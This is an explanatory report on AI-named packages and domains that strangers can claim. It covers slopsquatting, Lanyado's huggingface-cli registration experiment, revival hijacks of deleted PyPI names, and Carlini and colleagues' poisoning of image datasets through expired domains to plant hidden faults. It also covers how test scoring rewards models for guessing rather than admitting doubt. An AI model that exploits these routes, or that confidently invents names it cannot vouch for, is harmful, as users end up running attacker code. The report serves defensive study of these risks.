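# AI answers that name things others can later claim: unregistered packages, expired domains and reassigned identifiers

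## How an answer can turn false or dangerous after it is given

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often answer a question with a name. A programmer who asks how to read a file format gets the name of a software package to install, and a bank customer who asks for the bank's website gets a web address. Models also name code repositories and phone numbers. Public systems connect these names to downloads, web pages or phone lines, and whoever holds a name controls what it leads to. Names change hands, and many that nobody holds are open for anyone to claim. An answer can therefore become false or harmful after a model gives it, even though its wording stays the same.

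### Names and the people who hold them

A *registry* is the public service that records who holds a name. PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the registry for Python software packages, npm is the one for JavaScript, and domain registries cover web domains. A registered name is a short string that acts as a pointer, and the holder of the account it is registered to can decide where it leads.

PyPI's *Common questions* defines a project as a name for a collection of releases, a release as one version, and a file as what a user downloads. An account with the owner role can upload releases, add collaborators and delete the whole project. The usual install command, `pip install` followed by a package name, fetches the newest release under that name, no matter who uploaded it.

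Registering an unclaimed name on PyPI takes little more than an account with a verified email address. PyPI rejects names that clash with Python's standard library, names confusingly similar to an existing project's, and names its administrators have prohibited. Nearly any other name goes to whoever registers it first. PyPI's staff remove malicious packages when they find them, but PyPI (2026) describes itself as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them".

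An owner can also change what a package name installs, without giving up the name, by uploading a new release. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), quoting Seth Larson of PyPI, reported in July that PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. This protects users who request an old version by number, but users who give only the name still get the owner's latest release.

### Three claims in one instruction

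Advice such as "install X" or "log in at Y" contains three claims: that the name exists, meaning somebody holds it and it leads somewhere; that it leads to the thing meant; and that what it leads to is safe to use. A name must exist to lead to the right thing, but otherwise one claim can easily be true while another is false. A wrong package may be harmless, and the right one may be unsafe because a thief has got into the owner's account and uploaded a tampered release.

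In 2025, the internet security company Netcraft tested log-in questions for its report *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Researchers used everyday wording to ask models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, now several generations old, where to log in to 50 brands. The models gave 97 domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand. Another 28 were unregistered, parked (registered but with no real site) or inactive, and the last 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

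Netcraft treats all 33 misses as potentially harmful, although they involve rather different situations. Anyone can buy an unregistered domain, but a stranger cannot simply take one that a business is using.

Even the claim that a name exists can be true on one date and false on another. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) label a name "hallucinated", the literature's usual word for an invented name, if PyPI had no package under it or under a known alias on 23 May 2026. They add that an attacker or an honest developer may later register a name that doesn't exist today.

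### One name at three dates

Suppose a model tells a programmer to install a package, N, for reading weather-station records. Three times matter: the time of training, when the model learned what it knows about package names; the time of answer; and the time of use, when somebody runs the install command. The time of use may come seconds after the answer, or a year later if someone has copied the command into a script or instructions for others. The table shows what N leads to in three possible histories.

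| History of N | Time of training | Time of answer | Time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never registered, then taken by an attacker | Nothing | Nothing | The attacker's package |
| Registered, lapsed and taken over | The weather library | The weather library, or nothing | The new holder's package |
| Held throughout by an unrelated party | An unrelated package | An unrelated package | An unrelated package |

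**Never registered, then taken.** The model made up the package name N from plausible parts. At first, a programmer who runs the install command gets an error message and learns that the answer was wrong. Then an attacker notices that the model tends to give this name and registers it. The same command now runs without an error and installs the attacker's code. The claim that N exists has become true, but the claim that it leads to a weather library is still false. Anyone who grades the answer only by checking whether the name exists would now mark it correct, even though it has become dangerous.

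**Registered, lapsed and taken over.** N was a real package, a good weather library, when the model was trained, and perhaps still was when the model answered. Later the owner deleted the project. Deletion on PyPI is permanent and frees the name for any other user. Whoever registers N next inherits every old recommendation of it, including those that models learned in training.

How easily this happens depends on the registry. Woodruff and Challande (2024) reported in *PEP 763*, a formal proposal to the Python community, that PyPI let owners delete without restriction, npm let them delete only under limited conditions, and crates.io, the Rust registry, did not let users delete at all. They proposed that PyPI owners should be able to delete most files only within 72 hours of uploading them. The proposal lapsed in September 2025, after discussion made clear that a PEP was not necessarily the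 right place to set PyPI's policy.

In one of their examples, the maintainers of a package named codecov deleted it in April 2023, which broke many users' automated builds, and then created it again under the same name. Under the rule as PyPI now states it, anyone else could have registered the name before the maintainers did.

PyPI names can also pass to a new owner without deletion, but only under strict conditions. PyPI's *Name Retention* policy counts a project as abandoned only if its owner cannot be reached, it has had no release for twelve months, and the owner shows no activity on its home page. PyPI's maintainers try to reach the owner at least three times and stop after six weeks. Anyone who wants the name for a different project must also show, among other things, that the old package is out of use. PyPI does not transfer a name against the wishes of an owner who responds. Web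 domains change hands more easily, because a registration runs for a fixed term and a holder who stops paying eventually loses it.

**Held throughout by an unrelated party.** N has always belonged to, say, a hobbyist's music program, and the model attached the wrong purpose to a real name. At all three dates, the name exists but leads to the wrong package. Usually the programmer just gets useless software. The makers of the weather library can do little about it, because under PyPI's policy, having a well-known project elsewhere doesn't entitle them to a name that another user registered first. Whether the command stays harmless depends on the hobbyist, who now receives installations from strangers and may one day hand the project to someone else.

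A wrong or lapsed package name differs from an ordinary outdated answer because a stranger can acquire the name, usually for free, and then the people who trust the answer run the stranger's code. By contrast, a model whose training ended in spring may name a company's former chief executive in autumn because the company replaced that person after training. The reader simply ends up with a false belief. Nobody can become chief executive by noticing that models give a certain name, and the former chief executive gains little from the mistake.

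A name can pass to a new holder without causing harm. The PyPI name `hf` used to refer to a small independent package, which has since moved to another name. It now refers to a tool from Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models.

### How the problem came to notice

In an early warning published in June 2023, *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, Bar Lanyado, then a researcher at the security firm Vulcan Cyber, reported that ChatGPT recommended packages that did not exist and that attackers could register the names (Lanyado, 2023). It was still unclear whether anyone would install such a package.

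Lanyado tested that at a second firm, Lasso Security. He asked four models programming questions and repeatedly got the instruction `pip install huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face offered a command-line program called huggingface-cli, but users got it by installing the package `huggingface_hub` with an extra option. No one had registered the name huggingface-cli on PyPI. Lanyado registered it in December 2023, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024).

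The package was a placeholder without functions. PyPI's *HuggingFace integration* page for it listed one version, 0.1, with a 745-byte source file and no description. Automated scanners download almost everything new on PyPI, so Lanyado uploaded a second dummy package under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from scanners alone.

Lanyado reported in March 2024, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, that his placeholder package had received more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. He also found the command to install it in public code from several large companies. Alibaba's installation instructions for a research project called GraphTranslator, for example, referred to the placeholder by February 2024. Anyone who followed those instructions installed Lanyado's package without having asked a model anything.

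It is harder to establish how much of this the models caused. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and noted that their cause was unclear. A server that rebuilds a program every night can install the same package hundreds of times, and comparing the count with that of a dummy package nobody uses does not correct for these repeat installs. Also, because huggingface-cli was the real name of the program, a person could easily guess that the package had the same name. Models repeated this mistake, but Alibaba's instructions do not show whether the error there came from a model or a person.

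The experiment shows that an invented name can attract thousands of installations and spread into the documentation of a large company, but it does not measure how many of those installations began with a model. Lanyado's upload made the first of the three claims true and left the second false. The third was true only because he chose to upload something harmless. Uploading an empty package to protect a name also conflicts with PyPI's policy, which classes empty packages as name squatting and makes them liable to removal.

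The correct command has changed since then. In 2024 The Register gave it as `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* now leaves out the bracketed option because the command-line tool comes with the main package. An answer that gives the older form is only out of date, since the package name in it still belongs to Hugging Face.

Registering a package name because language models tend to invent it has been called *slopsquatting* since April 2025. Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, coined the word from "slop", a dismissive term for low-quality AI output, and "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspellings of popular names to catch people who mistype them. The developer Andrew Nesbitt brought the word into wider use, and Willison (2025) repeated the definition on 12 April, crediting Larson.

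The web has the same problem with *phantom domains*, which are domains invented by a model that someone has registered or could register. In a 2026 study, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted about 250,000 that were still unregistered.

### Confidence and how to score it

One obvious remedy is for a model to state its confidence in each name, so that users know which to distrust. A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches the share of its claims that prove true. For example, about 80% of the names it gives with 80% confidence are right.

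The common measure of failure here is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the claims into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. For each bin one takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. In the notation of Hillah and colleagues, who use ten bins of equal width:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

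Here $N$ is the number of claims, $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of claims in bin $m$, $acc(B_m)$ is the share of those claims that are true, and $conf(B_m)$ is the average confidence of all claims in the bin. A score of zero is perfect.

The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the average squared distance between each stated probability $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better:

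$$Brier = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A model gives 80% confidence to five package names, of which four exist, and 40% to another five, of which two exist. Its confidence matches the share of names that exist in each group, so its ECE is 0. The squared errors add up to 0.8 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, for a Brier score of 0.20 across the ten names. A second model gives 60% to all ten. Six of them exist, so its ECE is also 0, even though its confidence doesn't help the user decide which names to trust. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.24, because the Brier score, unlike the ECE, also depends on how well a model separates names that exist from names that don't.

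The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If a claim is true with probability $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and this is smallest when $p = q$. The argument takes for granted that $q$ stays the same whatever the forecaster states. Package names can break that assumption, because an attacker may register a name precisely because a model gave it.

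Suppose this happens to the one missing name in the first model's 80% group. If the test checks only whether names exist, all five in that group now count as correct. The Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.14. The ECE worsens from 0 to 0.10, but only because the model now appears underconfident. Neither score reflects that a user who follows the advice will install an attacker's package. A test of whether the names lead to the intended things would give the same result as before.

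Finally, a model can *abstain*, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. If the first model withheld every name below 50% confidence, it would withhold three bad names and two good ones, but it would still give out the missing name in the 80% group. Allowing a model to abstain may not be enough, either. Lanyado's test prompts told the models to say so when they did not know the answer, and all four still invented packages.

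### Three views and four questions

People who agree on these facts still disagree about where the fault lies. Some blame the models, which they think should invent fewer names and indicate uncertainty about the rest. The never-registered name best supports this view, since an attacker can exploit it only if a model first makes it up. Others blame the naming systems, which let strangers claim unused names and let old ones pass to new holders. The lapsed package supports their view, since the model's answer was correct and the user was still harmed. Still others blame the way developers and researchers score answers. They think a score should depend partly on what other people do in response to the answer, which a test that marks a name right or wrong on a single day leaves out.

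Four questions divide them:

1. Do attackers act on what models say? If they rarely do, an invented name is mostly a nuisance, and both stricter registries and a new way of scoring would be a lot of trouble for a small risk.
2. Does a lookup make a name safe? If it is enough to ask the registry whether a name is taken, developers can give models that tool and leave the registries alone.
3. Does calibrated confidence protect the user? Those who want models to admit doubt need it to, including for names that somebody registers after the answer.
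4. Do factuality evaluations, the tests that score a model's claims against reference answers or retrieved evidence, notice the danger? If existing tests already catch it, there is much less reason to change how answers earn their marks.

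## The view that models should invent less and admit doubt

Slopsquatting starts when a model invents a package name. If the model had named a real package, or said it knew of none, nobody would have installed the attacker's package. People who stress this see an invented package name as the same kind of error as an invented book title or birthday. The consequences are worse, because a stranger can use the error to get code run, but they think the remedy is the same, which is for models to guess less often and admit when they do not know.

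The case rests on a multiplication. The expected number of harmful installations is roughly

$$H = n \cdot r \cdot a \cdot u$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that name a package, $r$ is the share of them with an invented name, $a$ is the chance that an attacker holds that name when the user acts on it, and $u$ is the chance that the user installs it. If the other three stay the same, halving $r$ halves $H$. Model developers control $r$, and a few companies train the models that most people use. A stricter rule at PyPI would protect only Python packages and leave npm, web domains and phone numbers as they were. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, accordingly call the rate of invention "a measure of attack-surface volume", and they extend the point to web addresses and any other outside resource that a model names predictably.

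Admitting doubt also usually does little harm. A programmer who reads "I don't know of a package for this" spends a few minutes searching, while one who installs an attacker's package may have passwords or access keys stolen.

### Why training on true text still produces inventions

Researchers have a fairly good theory of why models invent things. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies an idealised case in which the training text contains no errors, nobody prompts the model and the world does not change. The text records *arbitrary facts*, which no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

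Suppose the text records 1,000 such facts, of which 200 occur exactly once. By an old statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind would be new. Facts that appeared once were nearly missed, so their share is a fair guide to how much the sample left out. About 20% of the output of a model that imitates the text faithfully must therefore be statements it has never seen. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

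Kalai and Vempala turn this into a lower bound. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, and on the assumption that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that occur once and $n$ is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007, and the term before it is very small when there are many falsehoods.

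Calibration has a special sense in this proof. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability make up the same share of ordinary text. A model could meet this condition without ever telling a user how confident it is, so the paper's title does not mean that a model that reports its confidence honestly has to invent things.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a more general bound by way of a yes-or-no test. The test presents plausible statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and asks which are valid. Any language model can take it: one counts the model as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. They prove that

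$$err \;\ge\; 2\,err_{test} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $err$ is the share of errors in what the model generates, $err_{test}$ is its error rate on the test, $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration.

The middle term should be small for package names, because plausible unregistered names far outnumber registered ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) puts the number of registered PyPI names at about 857,000. A model that misjudges 5% of the test items must therefore invent roughly 10% of the package names it generates.

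Both bounds apply to a base model, the result of the first stage of training, which uses text alone. They don't make inventions inevitable in the product people use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything.

Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear several times in its training text. Their example is references to articles, which authors advertise and indexes repeat. Package names look similar, because tutorials repeat install commands and projects list the packages they need. If so, the theory does little to excuse invented names in well-covered areas of programming, and predicts them mainly for obscure libraries.

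Some inventions don't fit this account. The name huggingface-cli, which Lanyado registered, was the real name of a program, so it was hardly a rare fact. Churilov suggests that tutorials and documentation often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of a module inside it, and that models from different companies learn the same wrong name from them. A model that has seen a wrong association many times may be quite sure of it, so asking it to admit doubt would not help.

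The framework also has a built-in limit. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to Kalai and Vempala's paper, makes explicit that a "fact" in the framework is any statement the source of the training text can produce. A package name that has since passed to a stranger would still count as a fact.

### Tests that reward a guess

After the first stage of training, developers train a model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent things after this because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining, however unsure it is.

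They looked at ten widely used tests and found this kind of grading in nine, including SWE-bench, in which models repair real software and a program checks whether the repair works. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains an invention. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says that tests encourage guessing but do not directly cause inventions.

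Figures from OpenAI show how this distorts a ranking. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul*, GPT-5 abstained on 52% of the questions in one test and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. That leaves 22% right for GPT-5 and 24% for o4-mini, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

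Simply telling a model to abstain does not undo this, as Lanyado's tests had already shown. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues propose to write the price of an error into each question. The instructions state a threshold $t$ and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $q$ then expects

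$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $q > t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle value, but its formula gives 3.)

The model in the earlier example gave five package names at 80% confidence, four of which were real, and five at 40%, two of which were real. The table shows its total score under three policies.

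| Threshold | Penalty per wrong name | Gives all ten | Withholds the five at 40% | Withholds all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −30 | −5 | 0 |

Under ordinary grading, the model does best to give all ten names, including the four that do not exist. At confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, it does best to withhold the five doubtful names. At 0.9 it should name nothing, and the user then loses six real packages along with the four invented ones. Abstaining can remove any number of inventions, but a model that knows little about packages would have to abstain so often that it became useless. Supporters of this view therefore want models both to invent less and to admit doubt more.

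The threshold has to appear in the question because users want different trade-offs, and no single model could be best for all of them if it had to guess which one applied. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an "open rubric" and want it added to existing tests. They argue that a separate test for inventions would have little effect because such tests rarely appear on the leaderboards.

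It is still unsettled how large the penalty for a wrong name should be. The 2025 paper treats all errors as equally bad. It acknowledges that an ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. A test of install commands could at least set a higher confidence threshold than a test of birthdays.

### How often models invent package names

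The standard measurement is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), which collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, collected 199,840 answers, and checked the names against the live registries in November. Hillah and colleagues used 189 realistic Python tasks from BigCodeBench, an existing benchmark, and added a stress test of 100 prompts of their own.

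| Study | Models | Prompts | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16, from 2023–24 | Stack Overflow questions and questions written by a model | 5.2% of names (commercial models), 21.7% (open models) |
| Churilov | 5, from 2025–26 | The same questions | 3.63–5.02% of names |
| Hillah and colleagues, realistic set | 6 | Tasks that use well-known libraries | In 0 of 1,134 code samples |
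| Hillah and colleagues, stress test | The same 6 | Requests for niche or invented libraries | In 244 of 600 code samples (41%) |

The prompts and the counting rules, rather than differences between models, must account for most of this spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in three of the four rows, and it invented a package name in about 5% of its answers to Churilov's Python prompts, in none of the 189 realistic tasks and in 24 of the 100 stress-test prompts.

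The prompts in the realistic set typically ask for a calculation with a mainstream library, so the model rarely needs to come up with a package name. Those in the stress test name a library that may not exist, and the model fails by going along with the user instead of admitting that it knows of no such library. Churilov's questions lie in between, since they describe a task and let the model choose the package. Over all five models, 2.3% to 3.1% of the names given in reply to Stack Overflow questions were invented, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% for questions written by a model. Researchers can also search for prompts that lead models to invent names. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes an automated search tool, HFuzzer, that provoked a greater variety of invented names than earlier methods did.

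The absence of failures in the realistic set is good news, but limited. Even if the 1,134 samples were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% could have produced none. The samples are not independent, because six models answered the same 189 prompts, so the true rate could be higher. Hillah and colleagues also counted only import statements, which load a library into a program. A model can write a correct import and then give the wrong install command, because the two names often differ. The package `opencv-python`, for example, is imported under a different, shorter name.

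That mismatch can also inflate the rate of invented names. Hillah and colleagues used a list of 15 common pairs of module and package names, without which 24 correct imports would have counted as inventions. Churilov also removed such cases. A related mistake is to count modules that come with Python as inventions because they have no entry of their own on PyPI. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a test of eight models, the Python rate is 24.7% when these modules are not counted as inventions and 32.3% when they are. *PackMonitor* (2026) uses a broader definition of invention that also covers names from another programming language's registry.

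A model's rate of invention also depends on the denominator. Churilov reports both the share of package names that are invented and the share of answers that contain at least one invented name. Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the worst result on the first measure (5.02%) and the best on the second (2.15%). It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented name. When it did answer, about 3.1% of its answers contained one, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never declined. GPT-5.4-mini's abstentions therefore reduced users' exposure to invented names, but they were not aimed at the answers most likely to contain them. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and at a higher setting it might choose better when to abstain.

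In the 2025 study, Spracklen and colleagues also collected names by asking the model, after each task, which packages its code required and which others would be useful. The second question encourages loose suggestions. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, so the two studies' rates are closely related but not strictly comparable as a before and after.

### Training the inventions out

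Spracklen and colleagues' *LLM Ghostbusters* is the most direct attempt so far to lower $r$ in a finished model. Their method, Adaptive Unlearning, trains a model on its own answers in a loop:

1. The model answers each of 20 programming prompts several times and then lists the packages its code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index and labels it valid or invented.
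3. The program sorts the tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) into three groups: tokens in valid names, tokens in invented names, and all the rest.
4. The training software adjusts the model, with a separate loss for each group. It makes several passes over the saved answers before it collects new ones.
5. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewrites it in other words for the same task, and the loop continues.

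A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For valid names the method uses cross-entropy, the usual loss in language-model training, which falls as the model gives the token a higher probability $p$:

$$L_{CE} = -\sum \log p$$

For invented names it uses *negative preference optimization*, which compares the probability the model now gives the name, $\pi_\theta$, with the probability it gave before the training began, $\pi_{ref}$:

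$$L_{NPO} = -\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{ref}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With the strength setting $\beta$ at 1, this simplifies to $\log(1 + \pi_\theta/\pi_{ref})$. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to about 0.10 once the name has become ten times less likely. The training updates therefore shrink as the name becomes less likely. *Gradient ascent*, an older method, keeps lowering the name's probability and can damage a model until it writes gibberish.

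The remaining tokens, which include the code and the punctuation, get cross-entropy again, to hold them near their old probabilities. In a first version Spracklen and colleagues left these tokens alone, and the model's programming deteriorated badly. The total loss is

$$L = 1.00\,L_{CE}^{valid} + 1.25\,L_{NPO}^{invented} + 1.00\,L_{CE}^{rest}$$

They applied the method to two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They chose prompts that provoke inventions, so the starting rates are high. The coding score is the share of tasks solved on the first attempt, averaged over four standard tests.

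| Model | Training | Invented names | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 21.23% | 66.98% |
| 7B | Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95% |
| 7B | Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57% |
| 16B | None | 27.75% | 77.40% |
| 16B | Gradient ascent | 13.75% | 77.35% |
| 16B | Adaptive Unlearning | 6.13% | 73.17% |

The smaller model's inventions fell by 88% and it did slightly better at programming overall, though it got worse on one of the four tests. The larger model's inventions fell by 78%, but its coding score dropped by about four points. Spracklen and colleagues suspect this is because of its design, in which only about 2.4 billion of the 16 billion parameters are used for any one token, but they did not test this. For the larger model, the choice of method involves a trade-off, since gradient ascent halved the rate of invention with almost no loss in coding score.

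Both of the method's losses contribute on the 7B model. With only the loss for valid names, the rate fell to 12.06%, and with only the loss for invented names, it fell to 12.42%. In one example, about a Python web framework, the probability of two invented names fell towards zero, while that of two valid alternatives rose from near zero to near one. Rewriting prompts also helped. In a separate comparison, the rate was 10.7% or 12.7% without rewrites (the paper gives both figures), 3.9% with six rewrites per prompt, and 6.3% with ten.

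The main weakness is the test, which uses 40 prompts that ChatGPT produced by rewording the 20 training prompts, so it includes no new tasks. The model may have learned which packages suit those 20 tasks without becoming more careful in general. The change was also less local than the word "surgical" in the paper's subtitle suggests. By a standard measure, the 7B model's output shifted by 0.08 on code and 1.42 on questions about packages, but also by 0.99 on general instructions. Finally, the labels depend on the saved index, so a name that an attacker has already registered counts as valid.

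Adaptive Unlearning makes a model invent less without teaching it to admit doubt. Other methods work while the model is writing its answer. *PackMonitor* monitors the package names and aims for no inventions. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, supplying the models with retrieved information reduced the rate of invented package names in Python code from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues object that checks of this kind slow down every answer and only work where someone has installed them, while a change to the model itself works wherever the model is used.

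### The best rate has barely moved

Sceptics can point out that the lowest rate of invented package names was 3.59% in the 2025 study, for GPT-4 Turbo, and 3.63% in Churilov's, for Claude Haiku 4.5. In between, the leading companies released two generations of models with more training data and more safety training. If that left the best rate about the same, saying that models should invent less seems to set a goal without a way to reach it.

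A like-for-like comparison might look even worse for the newer models. Churilov's data clean-up lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, and the 2024 figures did not go through the same clean-up. The old questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their results look better than they should.

Small models still often invent package names, although the usual reply is that the worst rates have fallen. Of the eight models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, one with about 1.5 billion parameters produced 100,896 package names, 48,330 of them invented. The evidence for the fall is that open models averaged 21.7% in the 2025 study, while DeepSeek V3.2, a leading model and the only open one in Churilov's test, is at 4.80%.

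A better reply is that hardly anyone was trying to reduce the rate of invented names. If Kalai and colleagues are right about the tests, developers spent those two years competing on scores that neither penalize invented names nor reward admitting doubt, so we would expect the rate to stay flat. This explanation would fit almost any lack of progress, but it also predicts that the rate should fall quickly once somebody trains against it. Adaptive Unlearning is an early test of that prediction, and the rate did fall quickly, in two fairly small models on 20 tasks. The objection is therefore a strong argument against waiting for better models, but a weak one against training them for this purpose. Nobody has yet published the same experiment on a leading model, and Spracklen and colleagues write that it exceeded their computing budget.

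The safety gained from a lower rate of invention is less certain than the formula at the start suggests. The formula treats $a$, the chance that an attacker holds the name, as independent of $r$, but attackers can choose which names to register. Claude Haiku 4.5, with the lowest rate per name, still invented 605 different names from about 40,000 prompts, and an attacker needs only a few that come up often, ideally in several models. Training that removed the rare inventions and left the common ones would improve $r$ far more than $H$. For a package that lapsed and changed hands after training, $r$ is already zero because the model didn't invent the name.

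## The view that naming systems are at fault

The best evidence against the naming systems comes from lapsed packages, where a model gives the correct name but a stranger has since taken it over. People who argue from these cases blame the rules that let strangers claim names cheaply and, above all, take over names that others still rely on. The former holder decides when to give up a name, but the risk falls on users the holder may never have heard of.

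This argument isn't specific to AI. Old scripts and printed manuals also point to names that now have different owners, and most of the measurements come from programs that nobody has updated. But a website's owner can correct a page quickly, while a model keeps recommending the names it learned until its developer retrains it or gives it newer information.

### Expired domains

PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes how a domain usually goes back on sale 35 to 80 days after its holder stops paying. The holder can renew at the ordinary price for up to 45 days, and then for another 30 days by paying a fee of $70 to $200 or more. The domain goes back on sale 5 days after that. The buyer controls the website and receives any email still sent to addresses at the domain.

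An expired domain can affect a model during training. Many of the image datasets that developers train on are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. One such list, LAION-400M, contains the addresses of about 400 million images. A developer who downloads the images a year after the list was compiled gets whatever those addresses return at that time.

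In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for addresses on expired domains that anyone could buy. They calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. Earlier experiments had shown that this small a share can be enough to plant a hidden fault in an image model. In such a case the model learns accurately from a source that has changed owners. Kalai and Vempala's theory of invention does not cover this, because it assumes that the training text contains no errors.

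The security of other names can also depend on domains. If a maintainer's PyPI account uses an email address at their own domain and that domain expires, whoever buys it can receive the messages PyPI sends to reset the password. TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks* reports that in 2022 an unidentified attacker bought the domain behind the Python package ctx and used the package to deliver malware. Anyone who recommended ctx was right about what it was for, and a ban on reusing package names would not have stopped the attack, because the package's name never lapsed.

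PyPI now checks daily whether the domains in its users' email addresses are about to lapse. When a domain enters the 30-day redemption period, PyPI marks addresses there as unverified and stops sending them password resets. A stranger can't buy the domain until at least 35 days after that period begins, so PyPI has time to act. Between June and August 2025, it withdrew verification from more than 1,800 addresses, about 1,500 of them in a first sweep. This is not a count of attacks prevented. Accounts active since the start of 2024 also have a second login factor, which a new domain holder would lack.

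PyPI acknowledges that the measure is incomplete. It does not detect a domain that is transferred without expiring, because PyPI assumes that both parties agreed to it. When users have lost access to an account, PyPI's staff may ask for proof from other services. If those services rely on the same lapsed address, an attacker can supply the proof.

### Deleted packages and renamed accounts

In 2024, the software security company JFrog studied what happens to PyPI names after their owners delete the projects. Its researchers published a package, deleted it and registered the name again from a different account. The install software showed the new package as an ordinary update and gave no warning, according to Hackread's *New Supply Chain Attack Revival Hijack Risks Massive PyPI Takeovers*.

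The Hacker News (2024) reported that JFrog found 22,000 packages open to this kind of takeover, counting only those with more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity. SC Magazine's *Widespread PyPI package takeovers likely with new supply chain attack technique* reported that more than 300 packages disappear from PyPI every month and that attackers had been exploiting this since March 2024.

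JFrog then registered some of the deleted names to protect them, and uploaded empty packages with a very low version number so that automated systems would not mistake them for updates. Dark Reading's *'Revival Hijack' on PyPI Disguises Malware With Legitimate File Names* reported that the packages still received nearly 200,000 downloads in three months. JFrog thought that most came from outdated scripts or mistyped names. Automated scanners must account for some, as they did in Lanyado's experiment with huggingface-cli. But the deleted names had once been correct, so requests for them arrived without anyone having to invent them.

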